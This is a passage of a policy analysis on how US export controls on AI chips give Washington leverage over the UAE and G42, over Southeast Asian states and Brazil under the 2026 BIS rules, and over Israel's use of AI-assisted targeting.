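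BIS could now approve, delay or refuse each sale, much as Eisenhower had held back aircraft from Chiang. G42 had used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and its investment fund owned shares in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By February 2024 the fund had sold its Chinese holdings. These announcements came from G42 itself and don't establish how thoroughly it removed the equipment.

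Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. An unusual contract, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, backed the deal. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says the companies drew up the agreement in close consultation with the US and UAE governments, and describes binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and "responsible AI". The embassy does not specify any use of AI that the "responsible AI" standards forbid.

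A month later the two companies announced a $1 billion project in Kenya that included a data centre and cloud services. G42 was becoming a supplier to other countries as well as a client of the United States. *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf*, a 2024 Washington Institute policy note by Elizabeth Dent and Grant Rumley, used the project to illustrate the promise and danger of such partnerships. It warned that an overprotective American policy could drive Gulf states to buy from adversaries, which is a modern form of the domino problem.

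### The campus and the first chips

In May 2025, President Donald Trump and the Emirati president unveiled a plan in Abu Dhabi for a 10-square-mile AI campus. It would eventually have 5 gigawatts of data centres, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42 would build the campus and run it with American companies. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) stated that American operators could use it to serve nearly half the world's population.

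The two governments promised to prevent diversion and to strengthen "know-your-customer" checks, in which a cloud provider verifies who is renting its computers. They reserved the compute for approved cloud providers and American hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud services. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centres. This could give the patron more control than selling the chips would.

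Later that month, the Emirati ambassador described further safeguards in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025). He called the arrangement a "Regulated Technology Environment", in which approved Emirati organisations would follow physical and cybersecurity protocols, with regular audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments. The first project, Stargate UAE, was a 1-gigawatt data centre involving G42, OpenAI, Nvidia and others. The UAE would also invest in digital infrastructure in the United States.

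Some members of Congress worried about putting so much compute in one foreign country. In a June 2025 letter to Lutnick, the House China Select Committee (2025) proposed that no country without an American defence treaty should host more than 10 per cent of the world's compute for training frontier models. The UAE has no such treaty, so the cap would limit its leverage over American companies, which it could threaten if it hosted a large share of their computers.

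G42 itself received its first large approval in November 2025, when the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed it and Humain, a Saudi AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the statement did not specify, and BIS would monitor compliance.

That was a small first instalment. If each chip draws about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, 35,000 chips need about 70 megawatts, less than 2 per cent of the planned campus's power. Washington could therefore judge G42's behaviour before approving more. The ambassador confirmed in May 2026 that the first batch had arrived. In October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that the campus's first 200 megawatts should start operating by the end of the year.

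G42 also offered a new way to monitor the chips. It is testing a system called the Common Operating Picture, which tracks every job on G42's clusters and every "token", the small unit of text that a model reads or writes. The UAE Embassy says the system is meant to verify in real time that only authorised users have access. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, welcomed the system and called it "a voluntary framework".

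### What changed in July 2026

The rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 removed the UAE from two lists of countries that raise proliferation concerns, including D:4. It also moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of NATO members and other close allies. Countries in A:5 can receive many military and dual-use goods under an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), without a licence for each shipment.

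This change by itself would have ended the license requirement for most chip sales to the UAE. BIS instead kept the requirement and exempted the buyers on a new list. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) grants the exemption only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list.

| Buyer in the UAE | Advanced AI chips under the July rule |
|---|---|
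| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence |
| G42 and a related company, Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence |
| MGX, a state-backed investment company | Licence needed, with a promise of favourable review |
| State-owned corporations, government contractors and other companies | Licence needed unless BIS adds them to the list |

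The Commerce Department gave military and economic reasons for the change. It cited decades of work with the UAE against Iran and its allies, and the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. It also noted that the UAE was the largest American trading partner in the Middle East, with more than $1 trillion invested in the United States. The department credited the UAE with strong export controls and a commitment to protecting sensitive technology, but none of its reasons concerned the safety of Emirati AI systems.

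G42 and Core42 must become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, or they will lose their automatic approval and have to apply for approval again. Days after the rule appeared, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. If that is a response to the deadline, the United States still has leverage over G42 and is using it to change who owns the company.

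The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide whether to add other companies, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which normally help to review export licences, have no stated role. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* that a former Commerce Department official had told Reuters there would no longer be room for debate within the administration. Licences for companies such as G42 had been contentious partly because the companies might serve Chinese customers.

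Exporters must still keep records, and BIS has an export control officer in the UAE. Approval does not override the general rules on dangerous end uses and end users. According to a legal note on Mondaq, a company headquartered in China still needs a licence to receive the chips in the UAE. A further rule, in November 2026, covers data centres in any country if they provide significant compute to Chinese companies.

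But the July rule does not mention the security and reporting requirements of November 2025 and attaches no new reporting duty to the chips. A licence's conditions normally apply to the goods shipped under it, so the earlier requirements may still bind G42 for its first 35,000 chips, while later shipments depend on the wider agreement between the two governments and on G42's voluntary monitoring.

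### Sorting the conditions

American officials have attached many conditions to the UAE's American AI chips since 2023. The table sorts these conditions, including those that the UAE or G42 offered, by what they require.

| Aim | Known conditions |
|---|---|
| Keeping chips from China | Licences for Chinese-owned companies in the UAE; approval of every end user; customer checks; export-control standards in the Microsoft agreement; limits on training models for Chinese military or intelligence use; limits on renting compute to Chinese companies; G42's voluntary tracking system |
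| Physical and cyber security | Protocols for buildings and networks; audits and outside validation; oversight by both governments; cybersecurity and data standards in the Microsoft agreement; the security and reporting requirements of November 2025 |
| Investment in the United States | Matching investment in American AI infrastructure, which the UAE reaffirmed in July 2026 |
| Limits on what the AI may be used for | General export rules on weapons of mass destruction; an undefined "responsible AI" standard in the Microsoft agreement |

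Only the last row bears on risky deployment, and it is nearly empty. No published condition requires the Emirati government or G42 to test a system before using it, keep a person in charge of its decisions, or report an accident, and none forbids a particular civilian use. The "responsible AI" standard might include some of these rules, but its description is too vague to show that it does. The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* refers to efforts to "responsibly deploy AI infrastructure", which is no clearer.

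The rule that comes closest to restricting how a model is used applies only to Chinese customers. Under a policy BIS announced in May 2025, a supplier may need a licence if it knows that its chips will train a model for a Chinese company and that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An Emirati data centre could train a targeting model for the UAE's own army without breaching that policy.

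The July rule also removed a limit on use. Previously, exporters needed a licence to supply any controlled item they knew was for Emirati rockets or drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) announced an end to restrictions on support for the country's drone programmes. The old limit was about the spread of missiles, but it would also have covered software that let a long-range drone choose its own targets. The July rule also allowed the Emirati armed forces to receive AI chips without a licence.

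The investment conditions also discourage caution, because an American president who cut off the chips over a reckless deployment would now put some Emirati investment at risk. The UAE has announced plans to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE-US*. In return, the United States promised to make Emirati investment easier. Companies on the new list will have fewer mandatory filings with the committee that screens foreign investment, according to Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*.

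### Did leverage work, or did the patron give it up?

On one reading, American leverage over the UAE worked. The licence requirement took effect in November 2023, and G42 announced its break with Chinese hardware within weeks. Xiao said in January 2026 that the company had spent more than two years showing its American partners that they could rely on it. The threat of an American cut-off also made G42 more dependent, since a company without Chinese equipment has more to lose if American supplies stop. Cha's powerplay works in the same way. The later relaxation of the controls also fits this reading, because a client has little reason to comply if the patron never rewards it.

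The timing makes this account persuasive on China, but the demand was easy to meet because American suppliers offered G42 better chips, Microsoft's money and a part in a huge new campus. In the earlier model, B was low because the patron supplied an attractive substitute for what it wanted the client to give up. A patron asking for a delay to a useful military system would have no comparable substitute to offer, so G42's compliance is weak evidence that the UAE would agree to such a delay.

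The other reading is that the United States gave up much of its licensing power once it needed the UAE. The Commerce Department's reasons support this, since it tied the upgrade to Emirati help in a war and to Emirati money. Freifeld adds that the UAE is the only country in A:5 outside the multilateral export control regimes, the groups of states that coordinate such controls. If a good record on controls had been the main reason, members of those groups would probably have received this status first. Pakistan won a similar concession in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration needed its help in Afghanistan.

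Senator Elizabeth Warren suggested that financial ties might explain the rule. She said that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company tied to Trump. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX used a digital currency issued by the same company for a $2 billion investment in the exchange Binance. These dealings give the president's family a financial interest in good relations with a client, which makes it harder to know what would lead him to punish it. They don't prove that money influenced the rule.

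The United States can still amend the list, let G42's approval lapse, or move the UAE back into a stricter group. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, listed "downgrading the country's status" among the possible consequences for governments that tolerate evasion. But under individual licences, BIS could hold up a shipment by not answering an application, so the client had to persuade it to act. Buyers on the list now receive chips unless an official persuades the government to stop them. BIS expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year for all kinds of goods, which would also give it that many fewer routine occasions to ask what a buyer intends to do.

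The reverse-leverage reading therefore explains July 2026 better, while the leverage reading explains 2023 and 2024. Even in those years, when the United States had its strongest hold over G42, its known demands were mostly about China and security. There is no sign that the United States had tried to make Emirati AI safer before it lost its licence power.

### Saudi Arabia's slower path

A comparison with Saudi Arabia shows that the UAE's special treatment depended on more than a wish for chips. In November 2025, Saudi Arabia's Humain and the UAE's G42 received approval for the same number of chips, on conditions described in the same words. Eight months later, of the two countries, only the UAE joined A:5, and the new list of companies does not include Humain.

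The difference could reflect the UAE's help in the war, its investments, or G42's longer effort to win American trust, and one comparison can't separate these explanations. Nothing in the department's public statements suggests that the UAE moved ahead because its companies deployed AI more carefully than Humain did. The United States probably has more day-to-day leverage over Humain, because it can still slow the next licence, but its public demands are again about security and reporting.

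### The five questions in the Gulf

The UAE could not easily replace American chips, because Chinese chips were less capable and G42 had given up its ties to Chinese suppliers. The ambassador said "We are not hedging," but a client that wants more chips would have reason to say this even if it were hedging. The threat of a cut-off will weaken as deliveries continue. Suppose G42 wanted 500,000 chips in five equal batches, a risky deployment was worth as much to it as 50,000 chips, and the deployment had a 30% chance of leading to a cut-off. After the first batch, G42 would still be waiting for 400,000 chips, so its expected loss would be 120,000 and it would hold back. After the fourth, its expected loss would be only 30,000, and it would go ahead. In practice, chips age and G42 would want newer ones, so the United States would keep some leverage.

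The United States can monitor more in Abu Dhabi than in most places. Audits should show where the chips are, and G42's system is meant to show who uses them, but neither necessarily shows what users do with the results. A log that tracks every token could help investigators after an accident. However, its stated purpose is to catch unauthorised users, so an authorised user with a reckless plan would pass the check.

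Washington's threat to cut supply was more credible before July 2026. Until then, BIS could delay a licence with few consequences for the United States. A revocation now would publicly rebuke a partner in the fight against Iran, and American companies that had built data centres in Abu Dhabi would probably object. The United States might still do it over a serious diversion of chips to China, since it has said that a country could lose its status for that, but it has announced no penalty for a dangerous deployment.

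It is also unclear whether Washington wants restraint. It wants the UAE to stay away from China, but it also wants to sell chips and see American AI spread. In the July rule, it said it also aimed to strengthen the Emirati armed forces so that they could do more for American interests in the region. An AI system that made Emirati forces more effective against Iran would serve that aim, even if it put civilians across the Gulf at risk.

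The UAE's resistance would depend on the deployment. It lost little by giving up Huawei equipment once American chips were on offer. G42 hopes to export AI services, so delaying a commercial product might cost it money, but G42 would also want to keep its American partners. The armed forces would be harder to persuade. If they believed that an automated air defence system could stop Iranian missiles, a delay in the next shipment of chips would probably not change their minds.

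## Country-wide chip licences and the rule of November 2026

The UAE negotiated its own exemption with Washington, but most other governments face American chip rules written for whole groups of countries. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered nearly the entire world, but the United States never enforced it. The rule that replaced it in November 2026 is narrower. In it, the United States also threatens to punish governments that let others break the rule, more openly than in any earlier American chip rule.

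### Three tiers of countries

The Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a top tier of 18 close allies, among them Taiwan and South Korea, that could import chips without limit. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, were in the bottom tier and could expect to be refused licences. The middle tier held every other country, from Israel, Singapore and Switzerland to Yemen.

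Each middle-tier country could import a total equivalent to 49,901 Nvidia H100s, a leading chip of 2023, through the end of 2027, not counting small orders. A local company could apply for a separate allowance that rose from about 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 to 320,000 at the end of 2027. To get it, the company had to meet strict security standards and show that it was trying to cut its ties to Chinese suppliers. Four American departments would review the application, and "strongly encouraged" the company's government to give Washington assurances first.

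The caps would have allowed fewer chips as each chip became more powerful. CSIS calculated that 50,000 H100s have about the same computing power as 13,200 of Nvidia's GB300s. G42's first large approval, in November 2025, was for more than two and a half times a middle-tier country's whole allocation.

Allies objected to their rank as well as to the numbers. Poland and the Baltic states had strongly supported American security policy after Russia invaded Ukraine, but the rule put them in the middle tier. Companies in that tier could earn more chips by improving their security, but CSIS describes the top tier as off-limits and says the rule aimed to keep the middle tier at least a generation behind in AI. A government that expects to stay behind however well it behaves has less reason to make difficult concessions. American firms objected that the rule let them place no more than 7 per cent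 of their compute in any one middle-tier country. Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have taken it over that limit.

BIS dropped the rule in May 2025 amid these protests, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies then spent a year and a half unsure which parts of it still applied. The November 2026 rule formally removed it, along with its controls on the weights of advanced models. It also ended a duty that would have required large cloud operators with worldwide approval to notify the authorities when they trained an advanced model. That duty was mainly a response to the worry that a subsidiary might send the finished weights to China, but through it the American government would also have learned of some very large training runs abroad.

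### Renting chips that a company may not buy

For years Chinese companies could legally rent chips that American law barred them from buying. A note by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a BIS opinion of January 2009, which held that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS confirmed that view in 2014. Data centres in other countries could therefore buy American chips and serve Chinese customers.

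Malaysia became a popular place to do this. CSIS reported in early 2025 that the country's data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. CSIS expected ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to be leasing 628 megawatts by then.

The new rule narrows this route with its control on data centres that serve companies from China and other restricted places. The control applies when a supplier knows that such customers will get "significant" compute, defined as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s or, at CSIS's conversion rate, 200 GB300s. If ByteDance used a tenth of its expected Malaysian power for GB300s at 2 kilowatts each, it would run about 31,000 of them, around 150 times the threshold.

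The rule adds up the compute in data centres that work together as one system, so operators cannot easily avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several buildings. It also applies to chips that an operator already owns. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts to rent a significant amount of compute to a Chinese company, it needs a licence. BIS is therefore claiming some control over hardware after delivery, which patrons have generally found difficult to keep. But for data centres that already serve such customers, the rule names "future export restrictions" as the penalty, and these matter little to an operator that has all the chips it needs.

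The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show someone. ByteDance could therefore rent chips to run TikTok's feed, but its provider would need a licence before ByteDance used them to train a large language model. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that recommender systems "do not pose the same national security threat". A rule about safe deployment would also need to distinguish between uses of AI. Both rules would be hard to enforce because the same chips can be used for either permitted or restricted purposes.

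### Licences for five countries

The rule's second main part requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. Chips for American-owned companies are exempt as long as the exporter files reports. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without a country licence, but it still needs a licence to rent significant compute to a Chinese company.

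This reverses part of the Diffusion Rule. In 2025 the United States wanted to limit how much compute its own firms placed in countries like Malaysia, and in 2026 it gave those firms an advantage there over local competitors.

| | January 2025 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Countries affected | Nearly all, in three tiers | Five new ones, plus data centres anywhere that serve embargoed countries' companies |
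| Limit on quantity | National caps and larger allowances for approved firms | No national cap |
| American companies abroad | At most 7 per cent of their compute in one middle-tier country | Exempt from the five-country licence if exporters report |
| Weights of advanced closed models | Controlled | Control removed |
| Governments that tolerate evasion | Encouraged to give assurances | Threatened with penalties |
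| The client country's own use of AI | No general limit | No general limit |

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never before seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau. Senior officials evidently cared about the subject, which makes enforcement more likely. BIS is also left to interpret and enforce a rule it did not design.

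### Megaspeed and the limits of inspection

The case of Megaspeed International, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows why American officials were unhappy with their existing export controls. Megaspeed reportedly made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The company denies that it evaded export controls.

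Two governments had already investigated Megaspeed. Singapore's police and customs service opened an inquiry into several companies in February 2025. Tham (2026) reports in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* that BIS officers visited Megaspeed in June 2025 to inspect its goods and documents and check whether it was using the chips as promised. Singapore eventually gave a former Megaspeed executive a stern warning for giving the police inaccurate information, and barred her from returning. The United States blacklisted the company and six affiliates only in November 2026, seventeen months after the visit.

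Nuclear inspectors in South Korea faced a similar delay, but they had particles that could reveal past work. A chip inspector can confirm that a server is in its rack on the day of the visit, but the server may leave the following week, or stay while a customer in China uses it through a chain of companies. The new rule therefore requires exporters and data centres to check their customers for direct and indirect Chinese ownership. That should catch careless operators, but a determined one can still hide the real customer behind a new company.

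Politics also partly explains the timing. The rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, having admitted a relationship with the former Megaspeed executive, and lawyers at Morrison Foerster noted predictions of intense scrutiny from Congress. It is hard to tell how strictly officials will apply the rule once this political pressure eases.

### Making governments responsible for their firms

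The rule's summary warns that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". The summary lists possible consequences: restrictions on imports from the country, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status in the export control system, and blacklisting or temporary export bans for the people and companies involved.

Unlike most chip controls, the November 2026 rule threatens a country's other exporters and chip buyers as well as the firm that breaks it, so the country's government has a reason to police firms that Washington cannot easily reach. Eisenhower tried something similar with Chiang's guerrillas in Burma and got partial compliance, as Elias's work would suggest when a patron depends on its client to act.

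Much depends on what "tolerate" means, which the summary does not define. It could cover only governments that ignore smuggling, or also those that try to stop it and fail. Suppose, as an invented example, that a country that does no policing has a 40 per cent chance of a serious case of diversion coming to light, and that careful policing would cut this to 20 per cent. The American penalty would cost the country 10, and policing costs it 3. If Washington punishes every country where it finds diversion, policing saves the government only 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is less than it costs. If Washington punishes only governments that made no effort, policing removes the whole expected penalty of 0.4 × 10 = 4, and is worth its cost. Whether the threat works can therefore depend on whether the client believes that Washington will recognise an honest attempt.

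The United States has enough penalties available to start with a small one, which the record of the 1950s suggests is wise. But one of the milder penalties, a new licence requirement for chips, would now have little effect on the five named countries because they already face one. It may have more influence on governments that are not yet subject to one.

### How the governments responded

Singapore moved fastest to show that it would cooperate. Its ministries were already talking to affected companies and American officials on 17 November, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). In a statement quoted in Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026), the government said it did not "condone companies using their association with Singapore" to break other countries' laws. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore does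 not enforce other countries' export controls, but offered to help American officials carry out checks there. That lets the United States see more of what happens in Singapore without having Singapore's police enforce American controls.

Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's reported revenue, but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there, and most of the rest never entered the country. Wong thought Singapore could manage if the rule reduced this trade somewhat. He was more worried about the supply of chips to companies inside the country. Tham reports that the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access".

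Malaysia had more at stake, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Garekar warned that the crackdown could end the region's boom (*Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, 2026). Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply and, according to AsiaOne, called the chips strategic assets. He said that Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports and could not "simply accuse" anyone. The next day a deputy minister promised a review of chip shipments with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

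By 1 December Malaysia was having trouble enforcing the rule. Johari asked Washington for a list of companies that import advanced Nvidia chips, because Malaysia had no proper records. He asked how the Americans expected enforcement "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). A government trying to avoid responsibility might say the same thing, but Washington could easily test Malaysia's sincerity by providing the names and seeing what Malaysia did with them.

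The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted an American condition that chips made by American companies in Malaysia could go only to the United States, but said he would not stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His account does not match the November rule, which mainly covers who receives and uses chips in Malaysia. He may have been describing separate trade talks. If he meant the rule, he and Washington understood its demands differently, and a client that misunderstands a demand can break it without meaning to.

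Brazil's government began by assessing the likely damage, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, writes that the licences could affect projects including a planned federal supercomputer and private data centres built with tax incentives. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the rule for giving no reason for Brazil's listing, and suggests that the reason is a project under construction at the port of Pecém. Without a stated reason, Brazil has no obvious way to get itself removed from the list.

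Four of the five countries belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, whose leaders met in Manila as the rule came out. The four could have negotiated as a group, but Anwar raised Malaysia's concerns with Trump there, and a Singaporean minister held separate talks with the head of BIS. This fits Cha's prediction that a great power will prefer to deal with small states one at a time, although each government also had its own reason to seek a better deal than its neighbours.

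### Early effects

The clearest result so far came in the Megaspeed case, when a client government restrained firms within weeks of a threat. Malaysia told the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to host, lease capacity to or do business with the seven blacklisted firms, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). This was an easy case because Malaysia could pass on names that Washington had supplied. Finding another firm like Megaspeed would require the records that Malaysia lacks.

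If the rule works, Chinese laboratories will feel it later, because data centres that already rent them significant compute have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS will consider each application separately. If it approves many, Chinese companies will lose little. If it refuses, they will have to find operators willing to break the rule, rent less than the threshold from many unconnected data centres, or do more training on chips in China. The first two options would show up as new cases of evasion, so a rise in detected smuggling during 2027 could as easily mean that the rule was hurting its targets as that it was failing.

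### What the rule leaves alone

The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the rule by saying that advanced AI could help people do dangerous things, such as develop weapons of mass destruction, disrupt computer networks and spread disinformation. These are risky uses, but the rule tries to prevent them by keeping computing power from companies based in China and other embargoed countries, and it sets no standards for anyone else.

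If Brazil obtained a licence for its supercomputer and then used it to run an untested system that controls part of the power grid or decides who receives welfare payments, the rule would give Washington no grounds to object. Washington would have even less control over a Malaysian police force that rented an American company's servers in Johor for a reckless surveillance system, because the chips in those servers would not have needed a country licence.

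The United States has gained leverage in five countries, where local chip buyers now need its permission. US officials could make that permission depend on testing or on reporting accidents, but they have announced no such condition. They are using the leverage for purposes unrelated to how these countries' governments deploy AI.

### The five questions in Southeast Asia and Brazil

None of the five countries can easily find chips as good as Nvidia's elsewhere. In early 2025 CSIS judged that Huawei was one or two generations behind, and China also needs its own chips at home. But the exemption for American-owned companies reduces the harm a licence refusal would do to these countries. If a Malaysian firm cannot get a licence, Malaysian customers can still rent from an American data centre in the same state. A refusal would therefore hurt the firm much more than the country's users, so it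 puts more pressure on local data-centre owners than on the government.

Washington can identify chip buyers more easily than remote users, because a Chinese company can rent access through a firm registered elsewhere. Exporters' reports and Singapore's offer of inspections will help identify buyers, and Nvidia's sales records could help Malaysia do the same if someone shared them. Information about buyers or users would not reveal that a local ministry was about to deploy a dangerous system.

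The United States has shown that it will punish companies, but punishing a country would do more harm to American interests. The News International puts Malaysia's semiconductor trade with the United States at 233 billion ringgit, so broad import restrictions would also hurt American buyers. Clients have also seen Washington abandon the Diffusion Rule after protests and exempt favoured buyers in the UAE, so they may conclude that complaints and investment can soften this rule too. Threats to penalise a few firms or slow down a licence are therefore more believable than the largest threats on the list.

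Washington clearly wants restraint on chip diversion and Chinese AI training, but it has not said it wants the five countries to restrain their own use of AI. Its exemption encourages them to use more American-run compute.

Their governments gain little from smuggling, which earns money for a few firms and damages everyone else's reputation, so a moderate threat may be enough to make them act against it. They would lose much more by turning away Chinese customers and investors, who helped pay for Malaysia's boom. Anwar's refusal to exclude Chinese companies suggests that Malaysia will quickly drop blacklisted companies but resist any demand that would make it choose between its two largest sources of technology and money.

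## Israel's military AI and its American suppliers

Journalists have described in detail how Israel's military uses software to help choose whom and what to bomb in Gaza. This is a known case of dangerous AI use, and the United States did not impose any of its conditions on chip buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia in response to such a case. Israel gets most of its imported weapons from the United States and much of its cloud computing from American companies, so the US government and several firms each had some chance to restrain it.

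### What the targeting software does

The war began after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and kidnapping around 250. Much of what outsiders know about Israel's targeting software comes from two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, whose reporters interviewed intelligence officers. Their reports describe three systems. Habsora, or "the Gospel", identifies buildings that militants may be using and generates targets "almost automatically", according to a summary in The Conversation. Lavender marks people as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. "Where's Daddy?" tracks those people and alerts the military when they return home, often to their families.

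According to Democracy Now!, Lavender's list included as many as 37,000 Palestinians. Officers said that early in the war the army let them adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind it. Longreads (2024), quoting the +972 article, reports that the check normally took about "20 seconds" per target and only confirmed that the person was male. Ynet reports that the army approved Lavender for wide use after a random sample suggested it was 90 per cent accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and the check would have removed only the women among them.

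The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account. In a reply to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict who might be one. Its directives require analysts to examine every target independently. Fortune (2024) cautioned that the officers were anonymous and their accounts unverified.

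The IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). The disagreement is over how humans check those targets, and a directive to examine them independently doesn't show that officers under pressure had time to do so. The check matters because software like this may recognise a person but cannot judge whether the law protects them from attack, as a legal analysis from West Point's Lieber Institute points out. For example, it can't tell whether a fighter has surrendered.

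A patron could have asked Israel for a minimum review time, or for a record of the evidence an analyst read before each strike, without first settling what Lavender is. Either change would have counted as restraint, even if Israel had kept the software.

### What Washington asked for

Under an agreement signed in 2016, the United States gives Israel $3.8 billion in military aid a year through 2028, including $500 million for missile defence. Congress added about $8.7 billion in April 2024. Israel's combat aircraft and many of the bombs they drop are American-made, which gives Washington far more leverage than any chip licence could.

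The Biden administration made some use of its leverage as an arms supplier. In February 2024 it issued National Security Memorandum 20, which required governments receiving American weapons to give "credible and reliable" written assurances that they would obey international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, and would not arbitrarily block American-backed humanitarian aid. Israel gave its assurances in March. In May the State Department reported that it was "reasonable to assess" that Israel had used American weapons in ways inconsistent with that law, but it accepted the assurances and deliveries continued. The Trump administration rescinded the memorandum in February 2025.

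The memorandum applied to weapons. It would have covered an American bomb dropped on a person Lavender had marked, but it didn't require Israel to explain how it had chosen the target.

In early May 2024 Biden also held back a shipment of 1,800 bombs weighing 2,000 pounds each and 1,700 weighing 500 pounds. He feared Israel would use them in Rafah, in southern Gaza, where more than a million people had taken shelter. He told CNN he would withhold further weapons if Israel invaded the city's population centres. Israeli forces entered the city and eventually took it. American officials said Israel had refined its plans to reduce civilian harm, and imposed no further penalty. Biden released the smaller bombs in July, and Trump released the larger ones in January 2025.

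This was the sort of small, believable penalty that had worked on Chiang and Rhee, and it may have made the operation slower and more careful. It did not stop the operation, because Israel had plenty of other munitions and badly wanted to take Rafah. Biden's larger warning lost credibility when he didn't act on it. In October 2024 the secretaries of state and defense gave Israel 30 days to let more aid into Gaza. When the deadline passed, the administration again imposed no penalty, although aid groups said Israel had missed most of the targets.

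The known American response to Lavender was milder still, an inquiry with no penalty attached. In April 2024 John Kirby, the White House national security spokesman, told CNN that the United States was looking into Israel's use of the tool, according to UPI (2024). The aid agreement, the memorandum and the bomb hold set no public rule for AI-assisted targeting either. Officials may have raised the subject privately, so these public measures don't show whether they ever asked for limits.

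### An archive of phone calls

The clearest attempt to restrain Israel's use of AI came from a company, Microsoft. Unit 8200 is Israel's main electronic intelligence service, roughly equivalent to the American National Security Agency. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, described how the unit came to rely on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The investigation used leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence.

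Unit 8200's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to store the calls of millions of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. In late 2021 he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Engineers from both organisations then built a separate area for the unit within Azure. By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, or about 200 million hours of audio, though the documents do not show how much of it belonged to the unit.

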